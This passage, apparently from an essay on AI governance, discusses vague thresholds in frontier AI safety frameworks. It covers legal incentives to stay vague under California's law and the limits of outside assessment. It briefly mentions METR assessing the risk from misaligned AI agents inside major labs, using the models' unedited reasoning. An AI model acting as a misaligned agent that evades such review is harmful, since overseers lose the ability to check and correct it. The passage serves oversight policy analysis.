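Yet a company that doesn't know which test will work can still decide, without any scientific advance, who will judge the results, what evidence they will see, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. It could promise, for example, to treat a threshold as met whenever an outside reviewer and its own staff disagree. SaferAI found that, relative to the best existing practice, companies scored lowest on governance, where other industries have had suitable methods for decades.

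Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 showed that vague wording doesn't always lead to delay, but a less cautious company could have waited under the same wording.

California's law may give companies a further reason to stay vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The more exactly a company describes what it will do, the easier it is to show that it did something else. A regulator could correct this by setting a minimum level of detail, so that the companies that give the most detail don't take on the most legal risk.

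Outside assessment is the most direct way to stop companies from assessing themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Outside criticism can also have some effect. METR (2026) prepared a second version of its review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

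Both exercises depended on the companies' cooperation, and METR could not impose a threshold or a safeguard on any of them. If a definition is vague, an outside assessor also has to decide what it means before judging whether a company has met it. Two assessors could read the same records and disagree about whether progress had accelerated "substantially", and the company could then choose the interpretation it preferred.
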